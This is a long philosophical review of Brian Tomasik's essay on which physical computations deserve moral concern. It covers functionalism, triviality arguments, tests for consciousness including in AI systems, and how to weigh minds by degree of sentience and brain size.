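# Brian Tomasik's "Which Computations Do I Care About?" and how much different minds should count

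## The question the essay asks and the view of consciousness behind it

*Which Computations Do I Care About?* is an essay by Brian Tomasik about which physical processes deserve moral concern. It covers people, dogs, insects, simulated brains and ordinary software. Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering, and was its research lead in 2016. He wrote most of the essay in 2013 for his website Reducing Suffering, and in July 2016 he added a critique of one of the essay's two main tests for which minds count. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with refining his understanding of consciousness.

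Moral weight is how much one being's suffering or happiness counts compared with another's, usually a human's. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and Tomasik treats it as a matter of degree. He writes as a hedonistic utilitarian, someone who holds that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves and that we should aim for the best total. He came, however, to put more priority on reducing suffering than on creating happiness. Anyone with that outlook needs to know what can suffer, and how much, before deciding almost anything else.

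Tomasik's starting claim is that this question has no well-defined answer of the kind we get when we ask which things have mass. Two people who disagree about the mass of a rock can put it on a scale. With suffering, he thinks, we have to choose what to count. Most of us do feel bound by what he calls "regularity conditions", so that two things which differ only trivially get a similar degree of concern. We already correct our reactions this way. People recoil when someone cuts open a corpse or stabs a lifelike doll, and they feel little for a cockroach, which has one of the more sophisticated brains among insects. On reflection most of them let what is going on inside override the recoil. Tomasik wants to carry the same habit into less familiar cases. (A lot rests on "trivially", of course. Someone who thinks living tissue matters will not agree that swapping it for silicon is a trivial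 change.)

### Consciousness and tables

Tomasik held a different view when he began discussing utilitarianism in late 2005. In *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, a companion essay on the Reducing Suffering website, he recalls that he then thought utility was a real quantity that was merely hard to measure. When a friend pressed him in 2007 on how he worked out the net utility of a mind, he answered that he ultimately made up something plausible. By late 2009 he had concluded that consciousness itself is not a basic feature of the world.

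Tomasik came to accept type-A physicalism, which he also endorses in the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016). On this view, there is only physics, and a full description of what a brain does leaves no further fact about whether it is conscious. A plainer name is anti-realism about consciousness, because the view treats "conscious" as a label we apply to physical processes and holds that nothing beyond those processes determines where the label applies.

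Tomasik thinks a person can be certain that it feels like something to be them, even though this is a matter of interpretation. He compares feelings to tables. He is certain that the wooden thing in the kitchen that has legs and holds up plates of food is a table, yet tables are not among the basic ingredients of physics. "Table" is a grouping that people apply to particles, and if they start eating off a flat rock, no hidden fact decides whether the rock is a table. He thinks feelings seem more basic than tables because brains represent their own states without trying, much as they see a face in a pattern of pixels, so people experience the abstraction already formed.

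Many readers will object that a pain, unlike a table, seems to exist before anybody groups anything. A thought experiment in Tomasik's *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014) bears on this objection. Suppose you describe to a stranger everything your brain is doing, but leave out suggestive words such as "feeling" and "awareness". The stranger will very likely conclude that you are describing an automaton. Because you are conscious, Tomasik infers that the stranger's concept of consciousness is broken. David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of why brain activity comes with experience at all, would infer that the description left something out. The thought experiment doesn't show which of them is right, and much of what follows depends on accepting Tomasik's inference.

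His functionalism is unusual for the same reason. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mind is what its parts do and how they interact, whatever they are made of. Most functionalists offer this as an account of what minds are, but Tomasik says it is for ethics and not for ontology, the inventory of what exists. We read algorithms into matter because doing so is useful. A model of you that includes a taste for a certain vegan restaurant predicts your lunch better than one that includes a taste for dog food. It also helps us decide what to care about. When the same program runs on a 32-bit and a 64-bit machine, the physical events differ, but a functionalist does not let that difference change how much she cares. Tomasik admits that he has often written as if algorithms were things that physics "instantiates", which makes them sound as if they exist apart from matter. He says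 it is better to describe consciousness as physics that algorithms approximately model.

If all this is right, a quarrel over whether frogs are conscious resembles the quarrel over the flat rock. Tomasik lists features that people take to be crucial, most of which he has heard someone defend:

- recursive language, which arguably only humans past infancy have
- the ability to reflect on one's emotions
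- the ability to lay down long-term memories of an emotion
- broadcasting of a stimulus across the whole brain
- reinforcement learning, meaning learning from reward and punishment
- any information processing whatever

Two people could agree on everything a frog's brain does and still disagree about the frog, because one cares about the second item and the other about the fifth. Tomasik calls this a difference of emphasis. Which of these features a frog has is still a factual question for biology.

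Tomasik doesn't quite keep to this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who shares his computational view of minds, argues that frogs aren't conscious because they lack reflective self-models. Tomasik grants that frogs may lack some of our abilities but says it is "a mistake" to conclude that such minds don't matter at all. By his own account, that conclusion can only reflect a priority he doesn't share.

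### The wall that runs WordStar

Anyone who cares about algorithms needs to know which algorithm a piece of matter is running. The triviality argument says that every piece of matter runs every algorithm. In *The Rediscovery of Mind*, John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall runs every program, including any that a brain runs.

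Hilary Putnam proved a version of this in *Representation and Reality*. He showed that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton, an idealised machine that steps through a limited set of states. Suppose the automaton goes through states A, B, A in three minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because its surroundings keep disturbing it. We can therefore define "A" as any condition the rock is in during the first or third minute, and "B" as any condition it is in during the second. Under these definitions, the rock has gone through A, B, A. Tomasik draws on a review by the philosopher Oron Shagrir for the consequence that, if the right functional organisation is enough for having a mind, the rock has one, and your brain has every possible mind at once.

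More ordinary systems have the same problem. A circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means 1, but OR if high voltage means 0. A utilitarian may worry that some equally contorted interpretation of a brain would count its agony as bliss.

Tomasik accepts that all these interpretations exist and denies that they deserve equal attention. His analogy is again the table. Any large block of matter contains the shape of a table, under some way of carving it up in thought, and nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape. We reserve the word for things that it is natural to see as tables. He proposes to do the same with algorithms, and to care about every interpretation of a system at once while giving the contorted ones very little weight. For assessing how reasonable an interpretation is, the main essay has this formula:

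P(interpretation | algorithm) ∝ P(algorithm | interpretation) P(interpretation)

The first factor on the right is how easy it would be to write the algorithm if you were told only the gist of what it does. The second is how common that interpretation is across the multiverse. Tomasik applies this to a video-game character with sophisticated cognitive algorithms that runs away when someone shoots at it. It could be that the character dislikes bullets, or that it loves them and runs to space them out and savour each one. The savouring interpretation fits the behaviour, but creatures that flee from rewards to savour them are rare, so its second factor is tiny. The character also has no code for thinking about savouring; it has code that makes it run and that lowers its reward when a bullet hits. Even if it were savouring bullets, shooting it now would still give it something it doesn't want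 yet.

The example is persuasive, but I doubt the formula is what persuades. To count how many creatures in the multiverse flee from rewards, one must already have decided which of them find bullets rewarding, and that was the question. The companion essay has a more careful version. Let p be a physical system, i an interpretation of it, and c(p,i) the computation that p performs under i. V is the moral value of a computation and w the weight of an interpretation, with the weights for each system adding up to 1. Then:

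overall moral value of p = Σ V(c(p,i)) · w(p,i,c(p,i)), summed over all interpretations i

One option is to make w proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into the computational ones. A translation that needs 100 extra bits then makes w about 10^30 times smaller. A computer's voltages translate into 0s and 1s by one short rule that holds everywhere in the machine. For the wall, w is very small because the rule has to include the whole run of WordStar, molecule by molecule.

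Tomasik's companion essay acknowledges that short translations favour trivial computations. Any event with a before and an after implements a machine that passes from one state to another, so simple computations are everywhere in physics and could dominate the total unless V gives them almost no value. He also considers treating w as a probability in the scientific sense, asking which computation best predicts the system's behaviour for its complexity. Given enough data, that method picks out the laws of physics, which describe the system accurately but don't help someone find out whether it is in pain. Simplicity therefore rules out far-fetched readings, but a person still has to choose the level of description at which minds appear.

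I find his prediction test the most convincing. If a model of a dog's brain shows its thirst signals firing, you can expect the dog to look for its water bowl. Interpreting a wall as also running the dog's brain, and therefore as thirsty, doesn't help you predict where any molecule in the wall will go next.

### Branches that never run

Chalmers excludes the wall in a different way. He says a real implementation must be reliable, meaning that the system would still have moved through the right states if conditions had been slightly different. Philosophers call this counterfactual robustness. Putnam's rock lacks it because the mapping covers only what happened in those three minutes.

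Tomasik lets counterfactuals affect the weight of an interpretation but doesn't require them. Like Mark Bishop, a critic of machine consciousness, he worries that if they were required, parts of a program that never run would affect what the program feels. Suppose a program is conscious by Chalmers's standard. You run it on one input, and you then hard-code that input's values and delete every branch the run didn't use. The stripped program goes through roughly the same steps on that input, but on Chalmers's view it is less conscious. Tomasik would rather say that dust blown by chance into the firing pattern of a brain for a second may count. He thinks Boltzmann brains, which form briefly out of random particle motions, matter ethically, and he is relieved that they are probably extremely rare.

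Tomasik's compromise is still partly open to his own objection. If counterfactuals affect the weights at all, deleting unused code still lowers the moral value of the run, though by less. He replies that this would be a problem for someone who thought there was a fact about how conscious the program is, but he doesn't think there is one.

### Johnson's objection

Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group looking for a mathematical theory of experience, thought that answer was the problem. He explained why in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (July 20, 2017), which his institute also published as *Against Functionalism*. He argues that functionalism cannot define suffering in a way that settles disagreements. Tomasik and Yudkowsky both think minds are computations, yet Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal and Yudkowsky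 is confident that they don't suffer. If functionalism can't settle whether dogs suffer, Johnson sees no chance that it can settle whether a simulated brain does. His version of the wall example is a shaken bag of popcorn, which under some ad hoc interpretation simulates someone being tortured, and he asks whether shaking it tortured anyone. He also thinks it is dangerous to believe that suffering is what is bad, that eliminating it is critically important, and that each of us must define it for ourselves, because together these beliefs could justify anything.

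In the discussion under the post, Tomasik cautioned that Shulman doesn't necessarily endorse what he writes. He also appears to have written a comment responding to the popcorn objection. There he grants that separating popcorn from ordinary computers requires conditions on what counts as a valid interpretation, and that these conditions make the theory more arbitrary. But he argues that anyone who already thinks human values are complicated has accepted far more arbitrariness than that. In another comment, also apparently his, he writes that functionalism has many "free parameters" but still perfectly captures how he prefers to think about consciousness.

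I think Tomasik has the better argument about popcorn. A silly interpretation isn't as good as a sensible one just because it exists. A commenter cited a test from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which is whether access to the process would help you solve the problem any faster. A bag of popcorn would not, because whoever devises the interpretation has to do all the computing. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* later made a full argument from computational complexity. In a 2024 passage quoted in *Abandoning functionalism some intuition pumps*, Johnson still maintains that there is "no privileged way to choose" between interpretations.

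In his reply, Tomasik concedes most of what Johnson claimed about disagreement. Two people who give the same features the same weight can settle a dispute by studying the frog, but if they weigh the features differently, they may know everything about the frog and still disagree. Tomasik had already accepted this by the 2016 interview. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, there may be no experiment that can decide between conflicting moral intuitions, and watching how each person's intuitions shift as they learn more would provide only a small amount of evidence.

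It is less clear how much this objection weakens Tomasik's view. One commenter pointed out that functionalism doesn't by itself make suffering indefinable, since a precise enough theory of what suffering does in a mind would be functionalist and would still determine which things suffer. Johnson replied that suffering would first need a crisp, objective existence, which suggests that he mainly objects to Tomasik's anti-realism. But wanting an objective fact that could settle disagreements about suffering is not evidence that there is one. Johnson does have one argument that bears on whether consciousness is real. When biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, "life" broke down into parts they could study, whereas the more Tomasik has tried to break down consciousness, the less certain he has become about what matters. Johnson takes this as a hint that consciousness is a real thing, but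 it could equally reflect how little anyone yet knows about the brain.

### After 2013

Tomasik's metaphysics did not change after the essay, but he came to call more things conscious. In 2013 he wrote that it "basically doesn't feel like anything to be a wall". In *Flavors of Computation*, last updated in June 2018, he counts any lawlike passage from input to output as a computation, and holds that every computation has some flavour of consciousness, however faint. He reasons that "consciousness" names a cluster of similar things, and that everything in the universe is some finite distance from the cluster's centre.

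Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Tomasik for Open Philanthropy, found this a strange way to use a concept. He argued that someone who likes contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine need not also like sea slugs a little just because the two aren't infinitely different. He called the view "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik replied that faint resemblances can matter to anyone trying to maximise something when the numbers are huge, and there are roughly 10^80 electrons.

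Muehlhauser's objection seems right to me, and Tomasik's own writing supports it. An electron can be a finite distance away and still have zero weight, because concern can fall to zero at a shorter distance. *Flavors of Computation* recommends deciding how conscious to call a thing by how much moral concern we feel for it, and by that rule Muehlhauser's zero is as legitimate as Tomasik's tiny fraction. Tomasik is less attached to the fraction than the argument suggests. He told Muehlhauser that he dislikes the idea of fundamental physics dominating his ethics, and that to some extent he would like to limit his concern to creatures such as complex vertebrates.

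## Tests for which processes count

Tomasik's two main tests are ways of extending concern consistently from minds we already care about, starting with your own, to minds we are still unsure about. If no hidden fact settles which processes are conscious, a test can't detect consciousness the way a test detects lead in water.

Suppose doctors make you unconscious, scan your body and build an atom-for-atom copy on the next table. When you wake up, you can't know whether you are the original or the copy until somebody tells you. Tomasik generalises from this to the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, under which two versions of your brain have equal moral weight if you can't subjectively tell which of them is you. "Subjectively" means from the inside, so looking in a mirror or asking the doctors doesn't count. Tomasik says that even he has trouble accepting some of what follows from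 this innocuous-seeming rule.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The first test concerns what the brain is made of. In a thought experiment that Tomasik takes from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to signals exactly as its neuron would have, so your thinking and behaviour stay the same. If the surgeons did this overnight, you would wake up unable to tell which kind of brain you had. By Tomasik's rule, the silicon brain counts for as much as the original.

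Chalmers needs more argument to reach this conclusion, because he thinks it is a real question whether experience survives the surgery. If the all-silicon brain feels nothing, then experience either vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, which would be a break in nature unlike any we know, or fades along the way. To illustrate the fading, Chalmers imagines Joe, a half-converted man at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink, and he complains about a din he hears as a distant rumble. He reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that the chips preserve experience, though he offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

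In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Mogensen resists the argument partly by assuming that consciousness is vague, which lets him avoid saying that experience fades in the middle cases. This does little to weaken Tomasik's position, because Tomasik already thinks the word "conscious" is vague, and he is deciding how to treat Joe, which doesn't require finding out what Joe feels.

The same reasoning covers the senses. If engineers gradually swapped the signals from your eyes, ears and skin for artificial impulses carrying the same data, you would notice nothing. A mind in a good enough simulation therefore counts as much as one in the ordinary world. Your memories could sit on a flash drive, or even on sheets of paper if anything could read them fast enough. (Tomasik is assuming that the way a brain stores memories isn't itself a crucial part of consciousness, which he thinks needs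 more study.)

Most of what a brain does never reaches awareness. You recognise a face, for example, without knowing how your brain classified it. Tomasik guesses that it wouldn't matter if a decision tree or a computing cluster in the next city took over that job from the neurons, as long as the answers were about as good and arrived about as fast.

Tomasik considers a program that stores the position of every proton, neutron and electron in your body as a long list of numbers, works out where each particle goes next, and replaces the list with a new one. He has "some trouble accepting" that this physics simulation is a version of you, since nothing in the program looks like a mind. (The uncertainty principle rules out this exact program, but one could track the full quantum description instead.) He replies that real physics also consists of mindless updates to particles, and that a mind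 appears only at a larger scale, as a picture does in a page of typed characters. Someone who spotted the mind in the numbers could even predict roughly how they would change without computing the particles.

Tomasik accepts that the simulation counts. He also accepts that a computer built of Lego, or a machine that performs one step every million years, would count if it ran the right algorithm. He is still not totally sure that a mind in software should count as much as one built directly in hardware.

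### What counts as you

All these results depend on the phrase "versions of your brain", which the criterion leaves undefined. Tomasik noticed this in 2013, when he asked how many of "you" there are after someone splits a brain in two. He wrote a fuller critique of it in July 2016.

"Tell" is also imprecise, and Tomasik sees no sharp cutoff for what counts as telling. If printing a true sentence is enough, a Windows computer can tell itself apart from a Mac by printing that it isn't running a Mac operating system. A person with severe aphasia who can't produce sentences would fail this test. We could let her press a button instead, but she may be unable to move or to steer her thoughts. We would then have to accept some half-formed thought, or perhaps say that a group of her neurons implicitly declares itself different from the neurons in another brain.

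As a replacement, Tomasik tries giving equal weight to every salient instance of your brain, whatever its material. This leaves unclear how much detail an instance must have. A simulation might get your behaviour right but leave out atomic-level quantum mechanics, and a small model might capture your general habits without including any neurons. The natural test is whether you could tell the difference from the inside, but he had just failed to define what that means.

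Tomasik now calls the criterion "slightly inadequate", but it seems more than slightly inadequate. It still rules out treating a silicon copy of oneself worse just for being silicon, but only for people who already agree that it is a copy of them.

### Minds that are not yours

Even a repaired version would not apply to most of the minds that matter. Tomasik can tell he is not a farmer in rural Mexico by checking whether he can do integral calculus, yet the farmer very clearly deserves moral consideration. For other minds he proposes the Criterion of Conscious Feeling, under which a mind counts if it can reflect, explicitly or implicitly, on its emotions as "something that it feels like" to have. The value lies in the emotions themselves. He includes implicit reflection because young children and animals without language probably have this sense of their own feelings but can't put it into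 words.

The criterion excludes dolls, characters in novels and actors feigning injury, however strongly we react to them, because they don't consciously feel what they display. Thermostats are a harder case, because a thermostat registers its own temperature and acts to change it, which is a sort of reflection. Tomasik is "pretty sure" he doesn't care about thermostats, or cares at most to an extremely small degree, yet he won't rule out worms. The wording of the criterion doesn't explain this difference. He relies on a sense of what full self-reflection involves, and says he won't try to theorise about it in detail.

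It also follows that brains which differ only in non-emotional ways matter equally. If you have read the last Harry Potter book and your neighbour hasn't, the only morally relevant difference is the emotions it produced. A pig running nearly the same algorithm for satisfaction as Socrates has comparable worth, at least as far as that algorithm goes. In theory, we could remove the parts of a brain that do no emotional processing without lowering its value, provided it stays conscious. Tomasik thinks these might include parts of the cortex, and he cites lesion studies in which patients remained conscious after losing up to 60% of it. But he doubts that anyone can separate the conscious part of a brain from the rest, and he compares the attempt to searching a box of stuffing for a ring, only to find that the stuffing was the present.

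Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, rejects the idea that only beings with emotional experience matter. His "philosophical Vulcans" consciously see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but they feel no pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also argues from the case of people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone, it would be odd for the loss of those faint feelings to remove all moral status. If they matter only a little, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than the rest of us, which he also finds monstrous. Tomasik's criterion gives Vulcans no weight of their own, because they have no emotions to reflect on, so anyone who shares Chalmers's reaction to killing one has a reason to reject the criterion.

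### The giant lookup table

Both criteria concern what happens inside a mind, so a machine that only behaves like a person is an awkward case for them. A giant lookup table picks its next move by finding its whole history and current state in a list and reading off the stored response. If someone insults a robot that works this way, tears run down its cheeks. Tomasik thinks the robot is probably not conscious, because the right processing didn't produce the tears.

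This is hard to reconcile with Subjective Indistinguishability, since the table would output claims that it was you and couldn't tell itself apart from you. Tomasik answers that there may be no "you" in the table to be fooled, since he could also paint "I feel indistinguishable from you" on a rock. He concedes that this is "a shady area" and that one can build the desired conclusion into the definition of "you". He has done so here, because his denial fits the criterion only with an added requirement about inner workings. That requirement also conflicts with his tolerance for swapped subroutines. If a table may replace the brain's face classifier, and then the next subroutine, we approach the full table by small steps. He answers that the closer a part is to the core of consciousness, the more he cares which algorithm it runs, though he admits the core has no clear edge.

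Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the table would have a mind indistinguishable from yours. His example is a version of the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead". A computer running an enormous spreadsheet workbook takes over from your brain and exchanges radio signals with your nerves. Each sheet has three columns. The computer finds the current state of your senses in the first, sends your muscles the command in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The workbook has many sheets because with only one, the same input would always produce the same response, and Blockhead could never learn.

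Pelczar discusses thinking before experience. He argues that beliefs are whatever directly causes the behaviour we normally take as evidence of belief. In a brain, he says, that cause is the way outputs depend on inputs, and the inner wiring matters only because it produces that dependence. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead merely follows a script. Pelczar replies that you would still have a mind if a demon had written down every possible response of your brain before you were born, even if the demon used those notes to push your brain from each state to the next.

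To argue that Blockhead has experiences, Pelczar adapts another of Chalmers's thought experiments, in which a switch swaps a patch of your brain for a silicon duplicate and back again. If silicon produced different experiences, an apple would flip between red and blue and you would notice nothing, which Chalmers thinks is absurd. Pelczar replaces the visual cortex with a workbook instead. He argues that flipping the switch changes none of your beliefs, and that a sane, sober person couldn't fail to notice their vision disappearing, so it doesn't disappear. He applies the same argument to every other kind of experience and concludes that Blockhead is as conscious as you are.

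This argument is strong when the workbook replaces only the visual cortex. The rest of the brain is still biological and receives the same signals as before, so it is hard to see where a new belief would form. But when the workbook replaces the parts responsible for belief, only Pelczar's theory that beliefs are input-output properties guarantees that the beliefs stay the same. Chalmers does not need this theory because his chips also copy the brain's internal pattern of causes. Tomasik can therefore consistently accept the silicon brain and reject the table, as long as he says plainly that the inner steps are part of what he values.

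### Short descriptions and rigged tests

In the Turing test, a judge chats by text with a human and a computer and tries to say which is which. A giant lookup table would pass. Tomasik proposes a modified test that borrows from statistics, where a model that merely memorises its data counts as a bad model. Scientists can score a model by its message length:

message length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe its errors

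The table makes no errors, but the first term is immense. Even if only two inputs were possible at each moment, covering every history of 100 moments would take about 10^30 entries. A good theory of a brain is compact and computes its answers. Tomasik suggests that the digital mind most likely to be conscious is the one that would be the best scientific hypothesis about how animal brains work, perhaps judged on psychology alone, not anatomy.

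In a related proposal, Jens Kipper ties intelligence to how much a system relies on data compression. Pelczar answers that compression only saves resources, and a mind that wastes them is still a mind. Similarly, warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a viable temperature, but they still keep it. This doesn't refute Tomasik's test, because he claims only that passing it makes consciousness likely and that failing it proves nothing. But such a test can't exclude the table either, so to exclude it Tomasik has to rely on his conviction that retrieval is the wrong sort of process.

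Tomasik worries more about tests that are too easy to pass. He cites Campbell's law, the observation that an indicator becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Recognising oneself in a mirror may be decent evidence of consciousness in today's animals, but a programmer could build a robot that passes by comparing the reflection with a stored picture of its face and saying "I see myself", or by moving an arm and checking whether the reflection moves too. Tomasik doesn't think such a robot is conscious. He considers his modified Turing test "pretty robust" against this sort of cheating, partly because it is so hard to carry out.

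A similar doubt arises about tests on real animals. The philosopher Jonathan Birch gives weight to signs that an animal evaluates risks and opportunities. Hermit crabs, for example, seem to do this when they trade off the voltage of a shock against the quality of their shell. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, plausibly without being conscious.

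### Two bits of code and nine neurons

Tomasik's own examples are programs a few lines long. In one, an object checks a variable called self.mood and sets its next action to "smile" if the value is "happy" or "cry" if it is "sad". Read literally, the code describes an object that reflects on its emotional state and acts on the result, which is uncomfortably close to the Criterion of Conscious Feeling. Without the suggestive names, the program only selects one of two outcomes based on a property of the object. In the same way, an object in water sinks or floats depending on its density.

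Perhaps a conscious agent has to simulate its options before acting. Tomasik takes a program that has learned a value Q(s,a) for each action a in each state s, and that picks the action with the highest value:

chosen action = argmax over a of Q(s,a)

He then adds a function called ImagineTakingAction. It copies the state into a variable named world and the action into one named myAction, looks up Q(world, myAction), and returns the number as predictedOutcome. The program now "imagines" the future, but it was already using this number, so it makes exactly the same choices.

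A defender of self-reflection could reasonably say that neither program has the property in question, because a variable that affects one line of code isn't an emotion and looking up a number isn't a simulation. But then the defender has to say what else an emotion or a simulation must do, and someone can write a trivial version of each added requirement. The examples make it doubtful that a one-line definition will work, though they don't prove that no definition could. Tomasik thinks a human's self-reflection matters more than these programs' because of everything else that accompanies it.

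Scientific theories have the same weakness, according to Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They take features that various theories link to consciousness and describe a tiny network that has each one:

- Signals that loop back need two neurons connected to each other.
- Synchronised firing needs three.
- Competition that settles into a stable resonance needs seven: three competitors, three inputs and one neuron to control vigilance.
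- A high score on Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman's complexity measure needs nine, in three loosely linked clusters.
- A loop of perception and action needs two, one to sense the temperature and one to switch the heater. That is a thermostat.

Adding attention takes only a few more cells. Size alone doesn't help either, since a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a line of three. Herzog and colleagues conclude that such features may be necessary for consciousness but aren't sufficient, and they want every theory of consciousness to be tested this way.

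They also consider granting each small network an almost vanishing consciousness, but then it isn't obvious why connecting two such networks should result in one mind and not two, or many. Tomasik takes roughly this option anyway. He thinks the paper wrongly treats consciousness as an objective, all-or-nothing property, and he would say that tiny networks don't have a high degree of what we mean by the word. He admits that counting overlapping minds is really confusing, but he doesn't expect a hidden answer, since he thinks we draw the boundaries ourselves.

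### Many indicators

Tomasik adopts the usual remedy for a rigged test, which is to use several tests at once. He would look at social awareness, the mirror test, reactions to injury, emotion-like displays, signs of personality and more, and he is more inclined to call an artificial mind sentient if it scores high on all of them. He used to dismiss the idea that AI would become conscious once engineers added enough parts, which sounded to him like taping feathers and a beak to a box and expecting a bird. He now compares consciousness to an orchestra, because no single instrument makes an orchestra and you can swap many of the players before it stops being one. He also cautions that intelligence may not indicate consciousness in artificial minds as it does in animals. An artificial mind might solve puzzles without feeling anything, or feel a great deal and be bad at puzzles.

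Research on AI consciousness has moved the same way. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) derives indicators from scientific theories and uses them to inform credences about particular systems. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort indicators into five levels, from outward behaviour to an organism's relation to its environment, and combine them with credences in the rival theories. Their illustrative results for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which level one thinks is critical. Tomasik would call much of that spread a difference of emphasis, whereas Chandaria and colleagues assume there is a link between organisation and experience to discover. Language models also make Campbell's law harder to avoid. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*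 (2026) notes that their training text includes diaries, fiction and psychotherapy, so they can pick up the signs of an inner life without anyone designing them to cheat. Even the modified Turing test looks vulnerable, since training a model to predict human text rewards something close to a good psychological model of people. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) acknowledges that this problem is partly unsolved, and calls for agreement across five dimensions and evidence about a system's architecture. The architectural evidence has to count for more, because behavioural signs that all come from human text will tend to agree with one another anyway. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) tries to remove the source of imitation by placing agents with no language and minimal exposure to human text in simple virtual worlds and observing which consciousness-related structures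 emerge.

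## How much a mind counts: degrees of sentience and brain size

If consciousness resembles an orchestra, a mind can have some of the instruments and lack others, and sentience comes in degrees. The degree matters a great deal for insects, because there are so many of them. Tomasik (2009), in *Sentience and brain size*, took a round figure of 10^18 insects, gave them a 10% chance of being sentient, and supposed that their suffering was a thousandth as intense as ours. That left the equivalent of 10^14 humans, against roughly 10^10 real ones. (He later said that he was still confused about consciousness when he wrote this, but the multiplication doesn't depend on that.)

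### Taking a human apart

Tomasik thinks that a human brain without the capacity for language would still have plenty of moral value. But if you kept removing seemingly unimportant capacities one at a time, what was left would eventually matter about as much as a rock. He reasons that if no single removal eliminates the value, it must have been spread over many components, some of which may matter only in combination. Carl Shulman calls these components "bells and whistles", the additions that make a bare algorithm such as reinforcement learning seem like another mind that deserves compassion. Removing them leaves roughly the program that checks its self.mood variable.

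In the main essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives some figures that he says he is making up. A human might count for at most twice as much as a dog, four times as much as a chicken and 150 times as much as an insect. People might also differ from one another, perhaps by less than 5 or 10%. He would rather nobody ranked them, because the differences are hard to measure and the ranking would degrade whoever came out lower.

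The stripping argument supports the gradual shape of these figures but not their size, since a value that never drops suddenly can still fall by 99.99% between a human and an insect. Consciousness does seem to stop suddenly in one case, general anaesthesia. Tomasik concedes that the difference between being awake and being under looks "pretty binary". He wonders, without offering evidence, whether this is an illusion because the drug blocks only the levels that could report and remember the pain, while lower levels are still in agony.

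A bigger difficulty comes from Tomasik's claim, in the same essay, that only emotional processing matters. Language isn't obviously emotional processing. If a surgeon could remove a person's language without changing their joys and pains, this claim implies that nothing of value would be lost, whereas the graded view implies that the person would count for slightly less. Tomasik could reply that language matters through the emotions it makes possible, such as despair about one's prospects. Or he could say that language is part of what makes the brain conscious, since he requires the stripped-down brain to stay conscious. But if nearly every capacity adds a little to consciousness, hardly any processing is safe to remove, and the claim that non-emotional processing doesn't matter applies to almost nothing. The reply about emotions avoids this problem, and it implies that anyone who weighs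 brains by size should count only the parts that contribute to feeling.

### Mouse+ and the sliced computer

In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik is undecided between size weighting, which gives more weight to the experiences of beings with larger brains, and equality weighting, which gives every individual the same weight. He admits that he mixes size and complexity in a messy way.

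Tomasik credits Robert Wiblin with one argument for giving bigger brains more weight. If we add machinery to a Mouse's brain so that the resulting Mouse+ can do everything the Mouse can and a lot more, surely the additions count for something. He calls this a dominance argument, after the game-theory term for a strategy that is never worse than another and sometimes better. The argument doesn't establish how much more Mouse+ counts, and a hedonist can give the additions no weight if they only help with, say, navigation. But bigger brains may also have more tissue involved in feeling. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and Tomasik notes that their hedonic hotspots, small regions involved in pleasure, are also about a thousand times larger.

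The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagined a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, and split it in stages:

1. Current flows along the wires.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise down the middle of each wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulator into that plane.
4. We pull the halves apart and have two computers running the same program.

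Someone who favours weighting minds by size can argue that the insulator changes almost nothing, so it can't have doubled the amount of experience. Each half would then be worth half as much as the original, and thicker wires would make a mind worth more.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, there would be no hedonistic objection to copying a brain in agony. And in an infinite universe, where every possible human brain state already exists somewhere, nobody could cause any pain. So there is one experience at the start and two at the end. Before the insulator goes in, blocking the upper half of a wire would make current flow around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs. Bostrom thinks cutting this link turns one mind into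 two, so the doubling happens at step 3 and the thickness of the wires is irrelevant. Tomasik says he may agree.

Bostrom then asks what happens if the separation is only partial, or if the parts are unreliable. Suppose each logic gate in a computer gives the right output with a probability of 0.99, and on one run they all happen to do so. If the gates were made less and less reliable, their outputs would eventually be pure chance, and a machine that happened to pass through the right states would no longer be running the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability, and since the gates are all equally unreliable, no part of the experience should vanish before the rest. He suggests that a partly reliable machine has a fractional quantity of the whole experience, perhaps 0.85 of it. A pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be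 less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

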